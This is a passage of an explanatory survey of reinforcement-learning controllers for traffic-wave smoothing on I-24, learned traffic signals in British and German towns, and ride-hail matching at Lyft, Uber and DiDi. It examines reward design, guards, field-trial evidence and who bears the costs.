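The gap makes this possible. Suppose the car in front alternates between 20 seconds at 5 metres per second and 20 seconds at 15. A car that holds a steady 10 metres per second gets 100 metres closer in each slow phase and falls back 100 metres in each fast one. To stay at least 10 metres away, it needs a gap of 110 metres before each slowdown. The drivers behind it then see steady traffic. If each phase lasted 40 seconds, the gap would have to reach 210 metres, so a limit on the gap limits which waves the car can absorb.

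Ordinary adaptive cruise control, which follows the car in front at a set distance, doesn't smooth traffic. *From Sim to Real* (Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which commercial versions made traffic waves bigger.

### What the driver gives up

Driving slowly and leaving large gaps could anger other motorists or let them cut in. INFORMS (2023), a society for operations research, says people might consider such driving "socially unacceptable". The driver probably loses little time. In a lane carrying 1,800 cars an hour, each car that cuts in and stays delays the driver by about two seconds, so ten would add 20 seconds, worth about 8 cents if the driver's time is valued at $15 an hour.

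The driver also saves fuel. In congested simulations of an early learned controller, *From Sim to Real* reports 16% lower fuel use for the controlled car and 10% on average for the cars behind it. With five cars behind, they would account for roughly three-quarters of the fuel saved. When the researchers replayed traffic from a road test, the controlled car's mileage improved by only 8%. For a ten-mile commute at 30 miles per gallon and $3.50 a gallon, that saves about 9 cents. On these assumptions, the driver roughly breaks even but has to put up with being overtaken.

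Cut-ins can also benefit other drivers, because large gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry and cars that move into them restore some of that capacity. Drivers behind the controlled car have conflicting interests, since a larger gap saves them more fuel but may also delay them.

### A reward that stopping would satisfy

The early controller, which the team tested on four Toyota RAV4s in August 2021, trained on this reward at each step:

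reward = 1 − fuel rate − 0.002 × acceleration² − 2 × gap penalty

The fuel rate is the controlled car's own consumption in gallons per hour. The acceleration term encourages a smooth ride. The gap penalty is 1 if the car in front is less than 7 metres away, more than 120 metres away or less than one second ahead, and 0 otherwise.

Without the last term, the gap penalty, the best policy is to stop. Suppose a car burns 1 gallon an hour while driving steadily and 0.3 while idling. Driving then earns 0 per step and standing still earns 0.7. With the penalty, the stopped car's reward drops to −1.3 once the car in front is more than 120 metres away, so driving is better.

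The problem arises because the reward measures fuel per hour, while the researchers wanted to improve miles per gallon. A stopped car uses very little fuel per hour but covers no distance. The team couldn't easily reward miles per gallon, because that figure is known only at the end of a drive and reinforcement learning works poorly with infrequent rewards. The gap limit helps because a car that must stay within 120 metres of the one in front has to travel almost as far.

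It doesn't remove the incentive completely. Each training run lasted 100 seconds, in which a car averaging 10 metres per second travels a kilometre. By letting the gap grow from 7 to 120 metres, the controlled car could drive 11% less distance and save the fuel needed to cover it. Over a half-hour commute, the same increase in the gap would shorten the drive by less than 1%. Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that training on short runs may produce behaviour that is worse on long drives.

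The researchers chose the weights and gap limits through what they call an informal search for values that saved fuel while keeping the gaps plausible and the driver comfortable. In effect, they decided how large a gap a driver should accept for the benefit of others.

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) made the benefit to others explicit with a reward that penalizes the average fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it. The reward also includes a small penalty for every second of gap, which subtracts 0.015 per step for a three-second gap, and a penalty of 0.6 for going outside the gap limits. They set these weights by grid search, which tries many combinations systematically.

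This version supplements the reward with a guard against stopping, which makes the car accelerate whenever the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. Another guard brakes as hard as the controller is allowed to if a slightly pessimistic calculation predicts a collision in less than six seconds.

### The controller on 97 of the cars

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system used in the 100-car test. A central program, the Speed Planner, sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. It set these targets mostly by averaging traffic speeds over the stretch ahead. If half of that stretch was moving at 10 mph and half at 50, the target would be 30, and the car would slow down before it reached the queue.

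The planner's commercial traffic data was about three minutes old. A wave moving backwards at 12 mph travels 0.6 miles in that time, so the planner had to predict current conditions and correct its prediction with reports the controlled cars sent every second.

On 97 of the 100 cars, a learned policy decided how to follow these targets. Its reward had the same kinds of terms as the earlier rewards, plus one for the target speed.

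| Term in the reward | Four cars, 2021 | Simulation study | 97 cars, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Controlled car only | Average of controlled car and 24 behind | Average of several cars |
| Comfort | Squared acceleration | Squared acceleration | Squared acceleration |
| Gap | Penalty outside limits | Penalty outside limits, plus a cost per second of gap | Penalty outside limits |
| Traffic speed | None | None | Squared difference from the planner's target |

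The new term also discourages stopping. Because it squares the difference between the car's speed and the target, the penalty for driving 30 mph below the target is 100 times the penalty for driving 3 mph below it. Lee and colleagues write the four weights as symbols and refer readers to a companion paper for design details.

The target speed lets whoever runs the planner influence how every car drives. In this test the planner set speeds for efficient traffic flow, but Lee and colleagues note that it could serve any objective. A road authority might use it to prioritise capacity, or a carmaker to favour its own customers, and drivers would have trouble noticing the difference.

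### Pressing the buttons on the steering wheel

The policy chose a cruise-control speed and one of three following distances (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds), and an onboard computer entered them by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The factory system still controlled the accelerator and brakes, kept a safe distance and responded when another car cut in. The policy could therefore make the car slower or more cautious, but could not make it follow more closely than the shortest factory setting.

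This arrangement suited cars that the team had to return to their manufacturers. It also made up for the policy's limited information about the road. Carmakers keep some of their sensor data private, so the policy received only a signal of whether the factory system had detected a car within about 80 metres, not the distance to that car.

A guard then limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. If that average was 40 mph, the setting had to be between 25 and 45. A second check kept the setting between 20 and 73 mph. The lower bound meant that the policy could not make the car stop, though the factory system could still stop it behind a queue. The upper bound let the cars go slightly faster than the legal maximum of 70.

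Lee and colleagues say these limits were set for social acceptability as well as safety. They were also easier to check than reward weights, as was the 27-second limit for the lifts.

The RAV4s in the fleet accepted direct acceleration commands, which gave the researchers finer control. But a controller that issues these commands has to ignore the car's own, including those from its safety systems, so the researchers had to write their own safety rules for that design.

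### Taking over

One of the RAV4s ran a controller with no learned driving policy. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes how the controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One kept the car slow enough to stop in time if the car in front braked as hard as possible. Another moved it towards a target speed, and the third anticipated what the car in front would do next. Using the lowest value meant that the safety rule could override the other two.

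The driver switched this controller on and off like normal cruise control. It could also switch itself off, for instance when another car cut in closely or the car in front braked very hard. The driver then had to restore a suitable gap by hand before switching it back on.

In the 2021 test, the researchers told drivers to switch the controller off whenever they had any doubt about it. Switching it off in one car among many risked much less than stopping the controller at the Yokkaichi tower, where several operators asked permission before doing so.

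An owner would have the same freedom, which could be a problem for a commercial version. Someone tired of being overtaken could go back to ordinary cruise control, and the cars behind would lose their fuel savings. The drivers in the 100-car test were part of an experiment and mostly stayed in their assigned lanes, so we can infer little from their behaviour about what owners would do. A carmaker could find out by lending the system to ordinary commuters for a few months and recording how often they switched it off.

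### What went wrong on the road

At high speeds, when the gap exceeded 150 metres, the 2021 policy began to slow down, which made the gap larger still. The penalty for gaps above 120 metres had worked so well that such gaps became rare in training, and the policy gradually lost the ability to handle them. Large gaps could easily occur on the road, because the car in front might change lanes or the radar might lose it on a bend. When the radar detected no car, it reported a distance of 250 metres.

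The researchers added a rule that gradually replaced the policy's output with gentle acceleration as the gap grew. The rule had 50% of the influence at 120 metres and 95% at 150 metres. A speed cap and a collision check kept the car from accelerating too much. The penalty had removed falling behind as a way to save fuel, but it had also left the policy untrained for large gaps.

The hand-designed controller had a similar problem. It lost track of the car in front several times during the November test. Assuming that the car was still moving at its last known speed would have been safe in the short term, but if that speed was low, the controller could underestimate the speed of traffic, drive too slowly and leave a gap too large for the radar to detect the car again. Hayat and colleagues fixed this by making the controller gradually increase its estimate of the gap until the signal returned,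 so that its own car would speed up.

The driver could not engage the controller below 20 mph. If it had switched itself off and traffic was likely to stay below that speed, the driver tried to follow its commands manually, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat. The driver may therefore have done some of the smoothing in the heaviest congestion.

The team also designed the system so that it could choose each day's controller using data from the day before. This makes good use of a five-day test, but the results are harder to attribute to a single controller.

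### Savings in simulation

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues tested their policy in simulated lines of 200 cars following six recorded drives on I-24. The table gives the increase in miles per gallon, averaged over all the cars, for two of those drives.

| Share of cars controlled | Other cars change lanes | Mostly free-flowing drive | Drive with many waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | No | 4.3% | 20.0% |
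| 4% | Yes | 6.1% | 15.4% |
| 10% | No | 7.3% | 29.0% |
| 10% | Yes | 8.4% | 18.6% |

Lane changes cut the benefit in heavy stop-and-go traffic because other cars fill the gaps the controller needs. The 15.4% gain in miles per gallon came with a 5% drop in the number of cars the lane carried. The paper describes this gain as a reduction of over 15% in energy use, but it works out to 13.3% less fuel.

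The savings on the real road were probably smaller. Hayat and colleagues expected controlled cars to make up only 1% to 3% of the November traffic. The simulated human drivers were also designed to amplify waves at low speeds. Real drivers do this too, but the saving depends on how strongly they do it.

### One wave on a Wednesday morning

The clearest measurement from the 100-car test concerns the RAV4 with the hand-designed controller. On 16 November, roadside cameras recorded it passing through a stop-and-go wave in the third of four lanes. Hayat and colleagues found that the variance of speeds, a measure of how much they differ between cars and over time, was 52% lower over the 400 metres behind the car than over the 1,400 metres in front.

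A longer stretch of road may include more variation simply because it is longer, so comparing equal distances is fairer. Their table allows this.

| Distance measured in each direction | Speed variance behind, compared with in front |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 74% lower |
| 400 m | 66% lower |
| 600 m | 62% lower |
| 1,000 m | 23% lower |
| 1,400 m | 5% higher |

The effect was strong near the car but had disappeared from the average at 1,400 metres. The paper's introduction says that variance was 50% lower over the 1,400 metres behind the car, but its table contradicts this. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) says that one equipped vehicle could influence 20 surrounding cars. That is close to the 24 cars that 600 metres would hold if cars in the jam were about 25 metres apart.

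This evidence is promising, but it comes from one car and one wave, and Hayat and colleagues give no margin of error. Waves also grow and fade by themselves. The researchers compared the car's lane with another lane, where the wave continued, but only by looking at plots of the traffic. A stronger test would measure many waves with the controller on and off.

The result also can't be credited to reinforcement learning, since the 97 cars with the learned policy used a different controller, which had much less direct control over the car. The 2021 road test of the earlier learned policy was too small to settle the matter. Four controlled cars drove in a line with seven ordinary ones, and there was little congestion that day. The researchers couldn't measure fuel savings on the road, so they estimated savings of 8% from a simulation that replayed the drives. In that simulation, the cars behind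 gained only slightly.

### Estimating fuel from video

Roadside cameras record where cars are but not how much fuel they burn, so CIRCLES uses models to estimate each car's fuel use from its speed, its acceleration and the slope of the road. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* notes that the project's energy results depend heavily on these models, and compares them with real cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The comparison matters because an error in how a model treats gentle acceleration, for example, could be mistaken for a fuel saving.

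A saving for the whole road also has to be measured against what would have happened without the controlled cars. Over five days, a crash or a change in the weather could easily hide a 10% effect or be mistaken for one. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, published in *IEEE Control Systems* in February 2025 alongside other papers from the project, gives an overview of how the team planned and ran the test.

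*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) studies how much smoothing the waves could reduce emissions. It uses a longer record, nine weeks of weekday mornings captured by the I-24 cameras between May and July 2024, well after the test. This record can show the possible reduction on an ordinary morning, but not how much of it a few controlled cars would achieve.

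## Traffic signals: dividing waiting time between drivers, bus passengers and people on foot

Extending the green light for one group at a road junction makes another group wait longer. The controller divides green time between drivers on a side street, bus passengers and people waiting to cross on foot, none of whom can switch it off.

Two programs from the 1980s still divide up that minute at many British junctions. MOVA runs single junctions, and SCOOT coordinates groups of up to 30. In *Green means go*, David Watts, an engineer at Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM), tells Searles that the authority has more than 750 junctions on SCOOT and more than 250 on MOVA. He says the systems work well for congestion but don't readily capture how many people are walking or cycling.

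### Learned signals on real streets

The British company VivaCity installed its first learned controller on Manchester's inner ring road in January 2020 (Dron 2021, *Vivacity demos AI junction control*). Cameras on poles detect nine types of road user, and a policy trained in a traffic simulator uses the camera data to set the lights. By 2021 one policy was running five neighbouring junctions, according to VivaCity's account in Highways News, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. Another junction ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. with automatic alerts for problems instead of constant human monitoring. The trials eventually covered 15 junctions.

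Researchers could easily miss this work, because much of it appeared in trade magazines and project reports. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) wrote in *The Real Deal* that to their knowledge nobody had deployed a signal controller based on reinforcement learning, although VivaCity's had by then been on the street for over two years.

In the German town of Lemgo, the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA ran two projects. KI4LSA developed a learned controller for a busy junction using cameras and radar, and KI4PED used laser scanners to detect people waiting at crossings. Fraunhofer reported 10% to 15% better traffic flow in simulation and gave an early estimate of 30% shorter waits for pedestrians, but neither figure is a field result.

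The best-documented street results for learned signals are still those from Greater Manchester in 2021 and 2022. Most other published results come from simulation.

### What the signal hardware guarantees

VivaCity's policy requests a stage, meaning a set of green lights that don't conflict, and the ordinary signal controller in the roadside cabinet carries out the change. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) describes the limits that the controller enforces at one Manchester junction, which the study reproduced in simulation: a minimum green time, a clearance period between conflicting greens and a fixed set of permitted changes. These limits are guards, like the ones on Tennessee's speed-limit signs.

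These rules prevent collisions but not long waits. Once the minimum green has passed, the policy can keep extending the stage by 0.6 seconds at a time, with no maximum. A policy that never gave pedestrians a green light would break none of these rules. This first study left pedestrians for later work, so its policy couldn't choose the pedestrian stage.

VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, told Dron that local authorities would choose the priorities and the AI would carry them out. An authority might favour cyclists at midday and traffic leaving the city in the evening. At school opening time it might favour lorries so that they don't idle beside children, though the children would presumably wait longer to cross. Greater Manchester's target is for half of all journeys to be on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, but VivaCity announced in 2021 that its first commercial version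 would focus on reducing congestion.

### Ten cars, one bus and an unseen pedestrian

Suppose ten cars, each carrying one person, are waiting on one road, and a bus with 40 passengers is waiting on the road that crosses it. The cars need 25 seconds to clear the junction and the bus needs 15, including the change of lights. Whichever goes second has to wait for the other to clear.

| Who goes first | Who waits | Delay counted by vehicle | Delay counted by person |
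|---|---|---|---|
| The cars | One bus, for 25 s | 25 | 1,000 |
| The bus | Ten cars, for 15 s | 150 | 150 |

A controller that minimises delay per vehicle sends the cars first, and one that minimises delay per person sends the bus first. In this example, the bus should go first if the controller counts it as more than six cars.

*Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton, 2021) based its reward on the total length of the queues in metres rather than the number of vehicles or people, so a 12-metre bus counted about as much as two cars. In simulations of a complex junction, this reward halved drivers' total delay compared with the MOVA control system. The study didn't include pedestrians or bus passengers.

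A controller that counts people needs the number of passengers on each bus. A camera can recognise a bus but may not show whether it carries 40 passengers or four, so giving every bus the same weight could hold up ten drivers for a nearly empty one. SCOOT can already give late buses priority, but VivaCity's engineers call this "a relatively blunt instrument" because it overrides the timings for everyone else.

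Suppose five people are waiting to cross on foot and the council's policy counts each of them as three drivers. If the sensors detect all five, they count as 15 drivers. If a parked van hides them from the camera and nobody has pressed the button, they count as zero. Pressing the button only signals that somebody is waiting, so the controller receives the same input for fifty students leaving a lecture as for one.

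### A reward that left pedestrians waiting for 14 minutes

The most informative study of these weights is also a simulation. In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) added pedestrians to a model of a Manchester junction and compared 30 rewards, each a weighted sum of a vehicle reward and a pedestrian reward. They trained ten policies for each reward and tested the best one. These are some of the average waits in normal traffic.

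| Reward | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 s | 850 s |
| Delay, 80% of the weight on pedestrians | 8.4 s | 47 s |
| Delay, 95% of the weight on pedestrians | 7.9 s | 26 s |
| Queue length, equal weights | 7.9 s | 16 s |
| Average speed and number of pedestrians waiting | 7.9 s | 15 s |
| Conventional vehicle-actuated signals | 10.6 s | 38 s |

In the first row, equal weights produced the shortest waits for vehicles but an average wait of 14 minutes for pedestrians. Each simulated run lasted 30 minutes, so if pedestrians arrived steadily and never got a green light, their average wait at the end would be 15 minutes. The policy had therefore almost stopped serving pedestrians, as Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton confirm.

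Moving from the first row to the third added only 1.5 seconds to the average vehicle's wait and cut the average pedestrian's wait by nearly 14 minutes. A council would surely accept that trade if it saw both numbers, but a team that measured only vehicles would have picked the first row.

Raising the pedestrian weight also did not reliably help pedestrians. When the reward was based on how many vehicles and pedestrians got through the junction, raising that weight from 50% to 95% increased the average pedestrian's wait from 24 seconds to 101, and vehicles waited longer too. An authority that wants to help pedestrians should therefore specify a waiting time rather than a weight, and check the result.

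Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton prefer rewards based on average speed or queue length because these did not need their weights tuned. The results support this preference in normal traffic. However, the printed formula for the speed-based reward adds a term that grows as pedestrians wait, which would reward long waits. The pedestrian waits in the table are short, so the program probably subtracted the term.

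Some of the policies from this study later controlled real traffic at the junction. The paper doesn't identify which ones, so the reward used on the street is unknown.

### How a side street can wait for ever

Drivers on a quiet side street can be kept waiting just as the pedestrians can. Suppose one driver is waiting to join a busy main road. Letting that driver out would stop the main road for 20 seconds and delay nine cars by an average of ten seconds each, or 90 vehicle-seconds in total. Keeping the main road green adds one vehicle-second of delay for every second the driver waits.

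If the controller looks 60 seconds ahead, it calculates that stopping the main road would add 90 seconds of waiting there and save the driver at the red light at most 60, so it leaves the main road green. It makes the same choice a minute later, and the driver waits until a second car arrives behind or a gap opens in the traffic. A controller that looked two minutes ahead would calculate a saving of 120 seconds and give the driver a green light.

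Learned signal controllers can give very little weight to later rewards. Both Manchester studies used a discount factor of 0.8 per decision. When a policy extends a green in 0.6-second steps, a reward six seconds away counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. This may partly explain why some policies ignored pedestrians, since stopping traffic lowers the reward immediately and most of the benefit comes later.

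A cap on the longest wait protects the side street without any change to the reward. If nobody may wait more than 90 seconds, the signals in the example would have to stop the main road at most 33 times an hour. Those stops would add about 50 minutes of delay in total, or just under two seconds for each of some 1,600 main-road drivers, who would hardly notice it.

When every approach is overloaded, there may not be enough green time to keep every wait under the 90-second cap. If the clock starts when a sensor detects somebody, anyone the sensor misses can still wait indefinitely. Starting the clock when the previous green ends avoids this, but the signals will then sometimes stop traffic when nobody is waiting.

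### When a sensor fails

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) tests a controller under sensor failures at a simulated four-way junction. A failed sensor reports a queue of zero, so the controller treats a full lane as empty. In the worst case, each group of sensors is down about 16% of the time, in long spells.

| Controller | Sensors | Average travel time |
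|---|---|---|
| Learned | Working | 202 s |
| Learned | Failing | 437 s |
| Learned, with random disconnections in training | Failing | 281 s |
| Fixed timings | None needed | 341 s |

When sensors failed, the basic learned controller did worse than signals that ignored traffic. Dropout, which randomly disconnects parts of the neural network during training, made the controller much less dependent on any single reading. Rodrigues and Azevedo also gave it the time since each approach last had a green light, partly to keep any approach from waiting too long. That time comes from the signals themselves, so it stays correct when sensors fail. But the reported averages cover all vehicles, so they don't show how long drivers waited in lanes with failed sensors.

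VivaCity's engineers had this problem during a street trial in Salford, next to Manchester, in June and July 2022. The project partners' report, UKTIN's *Smart Junctions 5G* (2023), reports that the sensors sent data over either the public 4G network or a new private 5G one. The policy made a decision every 0.6 seconds, but during one hour the data from one 4G sensor arrived up to 20 seconds late. The 5G network often failed completely, and somebody had to restart it by hand.

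Whenever a sensor lost its connection, the system substituted a "fail-safe value", which the partners don't specify. They write that this kept the junction safe but greatly reduced performance, because the system effectively couldn't detect any vehicles or pedestrians. The fairest choice for a crossing would probably be to assume that somebody is waiting, which would waste some green time but avoid leaving pedestrians without a signal to cross.

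SCOOT ran the junctions on the days when VivaCity's policy did not, so the fallback controller stayed in regular use, as at the chiller plants. UKTIN does not describe an automatic return to SCOOT when the data failed, although one would be useful when a junction loses its cameras.

### What the field trials measured

| Place and year | Compared with | Change in vehicles' journey times |
|---|---|---|
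| One junction in Salford, 2021 | Existing signals | 23% shorter |
| Two neighbouring junctions in Salford, 2022 | SCOOT | 13% shorter |
| Pedestrian crossing in Salford, 2022 | SCOOT | 5% to 6% shorter |
| Cambridge pilot | Recently recalibrated MOVA | About the same |

The first result is based on the most data. VivaCity's *Smart Junctions UK5G* gives an average of 55 seconds over 103,525 journeys under the old signals and 43 seconds over 57,660 under the new ones. The result applies to a single junction, although VivaCity has also described it as the average reduction in its real-world trials.

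The advantage disappeared when the controller was compared with well-tuned signals. VivaCity's own engineers point out that SCOOT's performance often degrades over time, by up to 30%, because recalibrating it is expensive. Recalibration might therefore have achieved some or all of the improvement in Salford. A controller that stays in tune by itself would still be useful to a council that can't afford regular recalibration, but the trials were too short to show that this one does. Watts hopes that it will make long-term validation unnecessary. That seems premature, since a policy trained in a simulator could also become outdated as a city changes.

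The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance. At the pedestrian crossing, journeys were 5% shorter than under SCOOT when the sensors used 4G and 6% shorter when they used 5G. The 5G connection was good enough only 61% of the time in the week of the test, compared with at least 95% for 4G at the other two junctions. The 4G test ran on Fridays and the 5G test on Wednesdays. The partners warn that they had very little data for this comparison.

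A bigger gap in the evidence is that the Salford trial timed only vehicles with number plates. Cameras matched the plates before and after each junction, so the trial left out cyclists and pedestrians and counted a full bus the same as a car with one person in it.

This matters most at the crossing, which is on a main road through the University of Salford's campus. The easiest way to shorten drivers' journeys there is to make pedestrians wait longer. The policy may not have done this, but the published results don't rule it out. The partners estimate that each 1% cut in journey times at a junction is worth £45,000 a year to road users. A business case built on these measurements would assign no cost to any extra time pedestrians spend waiting.

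### Cambridge planned to count everyone

Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) lists average waits for pedestrians and cyclists, bus journey times and measures of general traffic among the Cambridge pilot's measures of success. One site was an isolated junction under MOVA, and the others were in a busy area under SCOOT.

Connecting Cambridgeshire later reported that the system matched MOVA for motor traffic and brought "significant benefits for active travel", but didn't say how much time anyone saved. VivaCity published some findings from an external evaluation of the pilot, but they concern the sensors, which were as accurate as loops in the road by day and night. The controller needs accurate detection to take pedestrians into account, but these findings don't show that it used the information to shorten anyone's wait.

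The pilot also led VivaCity to develop an early green light for cyclists. Dron mentions that cyclists often complain about being held at a red light when they can see that their way is clear. The accounts of the British trials include many complaints from engineers about overcrowded cabinets, slow permits and unreliable networks, but none from people who used the junctions. The organisers could have collected some cheaply by putting a phone number on the signal poles.

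### Pedestrians and vehicles together, in simulation

A more recent study gives waiting times for both groups, but only in simulation. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Poudel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) modelled a 750-metre road through the University of North Carolina's campus in Charlotte. One policy controlled eight sets of signals, seven of them at crossings between junctions. The researchers estimated pedestrian numbers from the university's Wi-Fi records and vehicle numbers from 21 minutes of video.

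Their reward is designed to prevent long waits. The penalty at each crossing is e raised to a power, which is the number of people waiting times the longest wait in seconds, divided by 10. Five people with a longest wait of 10 seconds give a penalty of e⁵, or about 150. Doubling the longest wait to 20 seconds raises it to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Vehicles have a similar term with a larger divisor, so at these crossings pedestrians count for more than the same number of vehicles with the same wait.

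The total penalty stops growing at 100,000. Ten people waiting at one crossing are enough to bring it to that level once the first of them has waited about 12 seconds, and after that, further waiting by anyone on the road doesn't lower the reward. A cap on the wait itself would have avoided this.

The table gives average waits with twice the normal traffic.

| Control of the seven crossings | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
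|---|---|---|
| Fixed signal timings | 6.0 s | 42.6 s |
| No signals, drivers give way | 2.2 s | 25.9 s |
| Learned signals | 2.0 s | 20.5 s |

The learned policy improved on fixed timings for both drivers and pedestrians, so neither group was made worse off to help the other. Fixed timings are a weak comparison, however, because they give vehicles 40 seconds of green even when the road is empty. In normal traffic, the learned signals were no faster than having no signals at the crossings, as on the real road. Their advantage there would be safety, since they remove the conflicts that arise when drivers have to give way.

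Some of the improvement may also come from shorter crossing times. The fixed signals followed American guidance and gave pedestrians 16 seconds, including nine to finish crossing. The learned policy could end any stage after ten seconds, and Poudel and colleagues don't mention a longer minimum for pedestrians. The signals changed more than five times as often under this policy. A real signal controller would enforce the full crossing time, which people who walk slowly need most, and this could reduce the improvement.

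### Green for pedestrians until a vehicle arrives

London shortened pedestrians' waits at some crossings without machine learning. An ordinary signal-controlled crossing stays green for traffic until a pedestrian presses the button, and the pedestrian then waits for the lights to change. Transport for London reversed this at 18 sites, where the signals stay green for pedestrians until a sensor detects an approaching vehicle. Watts cites London's pedestrian priority as an obvious example of policy influencing signal control.

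Suppose a vehicle arrives once a minute and needs ten seconds of green. Pedestrians then have a green light for most of the other 50 seconds, so most can walk straight across. Under the old arrangement, everyone who arrived while the traffic had green had to press the button and wait, even if the road was empty. Drivers now slow down or stop briefly instead.

Transport for London reported in 2022 that people on foot saved a combined 1.3 hours a day at an average site, with little disruption to traffic. If 1,500 people a day used such a crossing, each would save about three seconds. The saving is modest, but it is a field result for pedestrians, which the published Salford figures don't include. The approach suits places with many pedestrians and few vehicles. On a busy main road, vehicles would trigger requests for green almost constantly, and the crossing would behave much like an ordinary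 one.

Learned systems could borrow the idea by making green for pedestrians the default whenever the sensors detect no traffic. This would also change who is delayed when detection fails. A pedestrian the sensors miss at an ordinary crossing can still press the button, but a cyclist they miss on the road at one of London's crossings has no button, so the light stays red until a car arrives, unless the signals also give the road a green at regular intervals.

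## Matching riders and drivers at Lyft and Uber: waiting time, earnings and fairness

When more people want a ride than there are free drivers, a ride-hailing company's software decides who gets picked up, who waits and which driver earns the fare. Since 2021 Lyft has based these decisions partly on a learned value function that estimates what a driver will earn after each possible trip. Uber uses a similar method in over 400 cities.

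The company writes the objective and runs the system. Riders can cancel a match and drivers can decline one, and each refusal costs the company money, so it has a reason to keep both groups reasonably satisfied. Lyft and Uber both report that riders and drivers gained from the learned values, but they report averages, which don't show how the benefits were shared.

### From twelve pickup minutes to eight

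Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain Lyft's matching with two riders and two drivers.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Rider 1, who requests a ride at 6:00 | 3 minutes away | 2 minutes away |
| Rider 2, who requests a ride at 6:01 | 10 minutes away | 5 minutes away |

A greedy rule immediately assigns each rider the nearest free driver. It sends Driver B to Rider 1, which leaves Driver A for Rider 2, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Batch matching collects several requests and compares the possible ways to assign drivers to all of them. It sends Driver A to Rider 1 and Driver B to Rider 2, which reduces the total to 8 minutes.

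Under batch matching, Rider 1 waits four minutes instead of two, because the software waits a minute for Rider 2's request and then assigns Rider 1 a driver who is a minute further away. Rider 2 waits five minutes instead of ten. Lyft's real batches last only a few seconds, but Lyft can also swap drivers after making a match. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that longer batches can make riders anxious about when a driver will come.

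Short pickups matter most when drivers are scarce. The nearest free driver may then be far away, and a driver on a long pickup can't serve anyone else. This makes free drivers scarcer and the next pickups longer. Economists call this cycle a wild goose chase.

For each batch, the software gives every possible rider-driver pair a score. It then picks the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each rider and each driver at most once. The company designs the scores to reflect its priorities, which can include short pickups, high fares or anything else it can calculate.

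### What happens after the drop-off

Lyft's value function estimates how much an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. Suppose one driver starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. and earns $300 before logging off, and another starts there at the same time and earns $150. The value of being in Oakland at 7 a.m. is then the average, $225.

Leaving out some details, the score of a match is

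fare + value of the destination on arrival − value of the driver's present location.

For the Oakland driver, a $20 trip to a place worth $215 on arrival scores 20 + 215 − 225 = $10, while a $20 trip to a place worth $190 scores −$15. Lyft's full formula is r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s)). Here r is the expected fare, p is the chance of a cancellation, d is the length of the trip, and V(s) and V(s′) are the values of the present location and the destination. As in the lift example, γ gives later earnings less weight.

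To see how this can change a match, suppose a third rider, nine minutes from Driver A and seven from Driver B, also requests a ride at 6:01. One of the three riders must now wait. Each trip pays $15, and each pickup minute costs 50 cents. A driver can expect to earn another $30 after dropping off Rider 1 or Rider 3, but only $18 in the quiet suburb where Rider 2 is going.

| Riders served | Pickup minutes | Fares minus pickup costs | Future earnings | Total |
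|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | $26 | $48 | $74 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | $25 | $60 | $85 |
| 2 and 3 | 14 | $23 | $48 | $71 |

If the software ignored the future-earnings column, it would serve Riders 1 and 2. Including that column makes Rider 2 wait because of their destination. The value of the drivers' current locations doesn't affect the choice here, since every option uses both drivers.

If the first two riders had been the only ones to ask for a ride, future earnings would have made no difference either, because both assignments would have given each rider a driver and left the drivers in the same two places. Apart from small effects of timing and cancellations, the learned values therefore matter only when drivers or riders are scarce. They influence which rider waits when there are too few drivers, or which driver goes without a trip when there are too few riders.

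### Values that change during the day

Lyft updates its estimates continuously. If the Oakland driver earns $20 and arrives somewhere worth $215, that trip points to a value of $235 for the starting point, $10 above the current estimate of $225. The program moves its estimate part of the way toward $235, for example to $226, and repeats this for other trips. In Miami, the values rose on New Year's Eve, when riders outnumbered drivers, and returned to the previous week's level some days later.

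Lyft calculates each value from a fairly simple combination of factors such as area, time and vehicle type. Azagirre and colleagues thought deep neural networks were not transparent enough to use in real time for such a critical system. Uber uses a deep neural network and retrains it every week, according to its paper *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*. The training data include drivers' idle periods, with a reward of zero, so that the network learns which destinations leave drivers without work.

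The Chinese company DiDi used learned values before Lyft or Uber did. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes the earlier methods, which sent the driver with the shortest pickup and later matched in batches without considering later effects. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, DiDi ran a system in more than twenty cities that stored a learned value for each place and time. It later introduced a continuously learning system in a major international market. *GenMatch* (2026) explains that DiDi's international service still solves a weighted matching problem for each batch.

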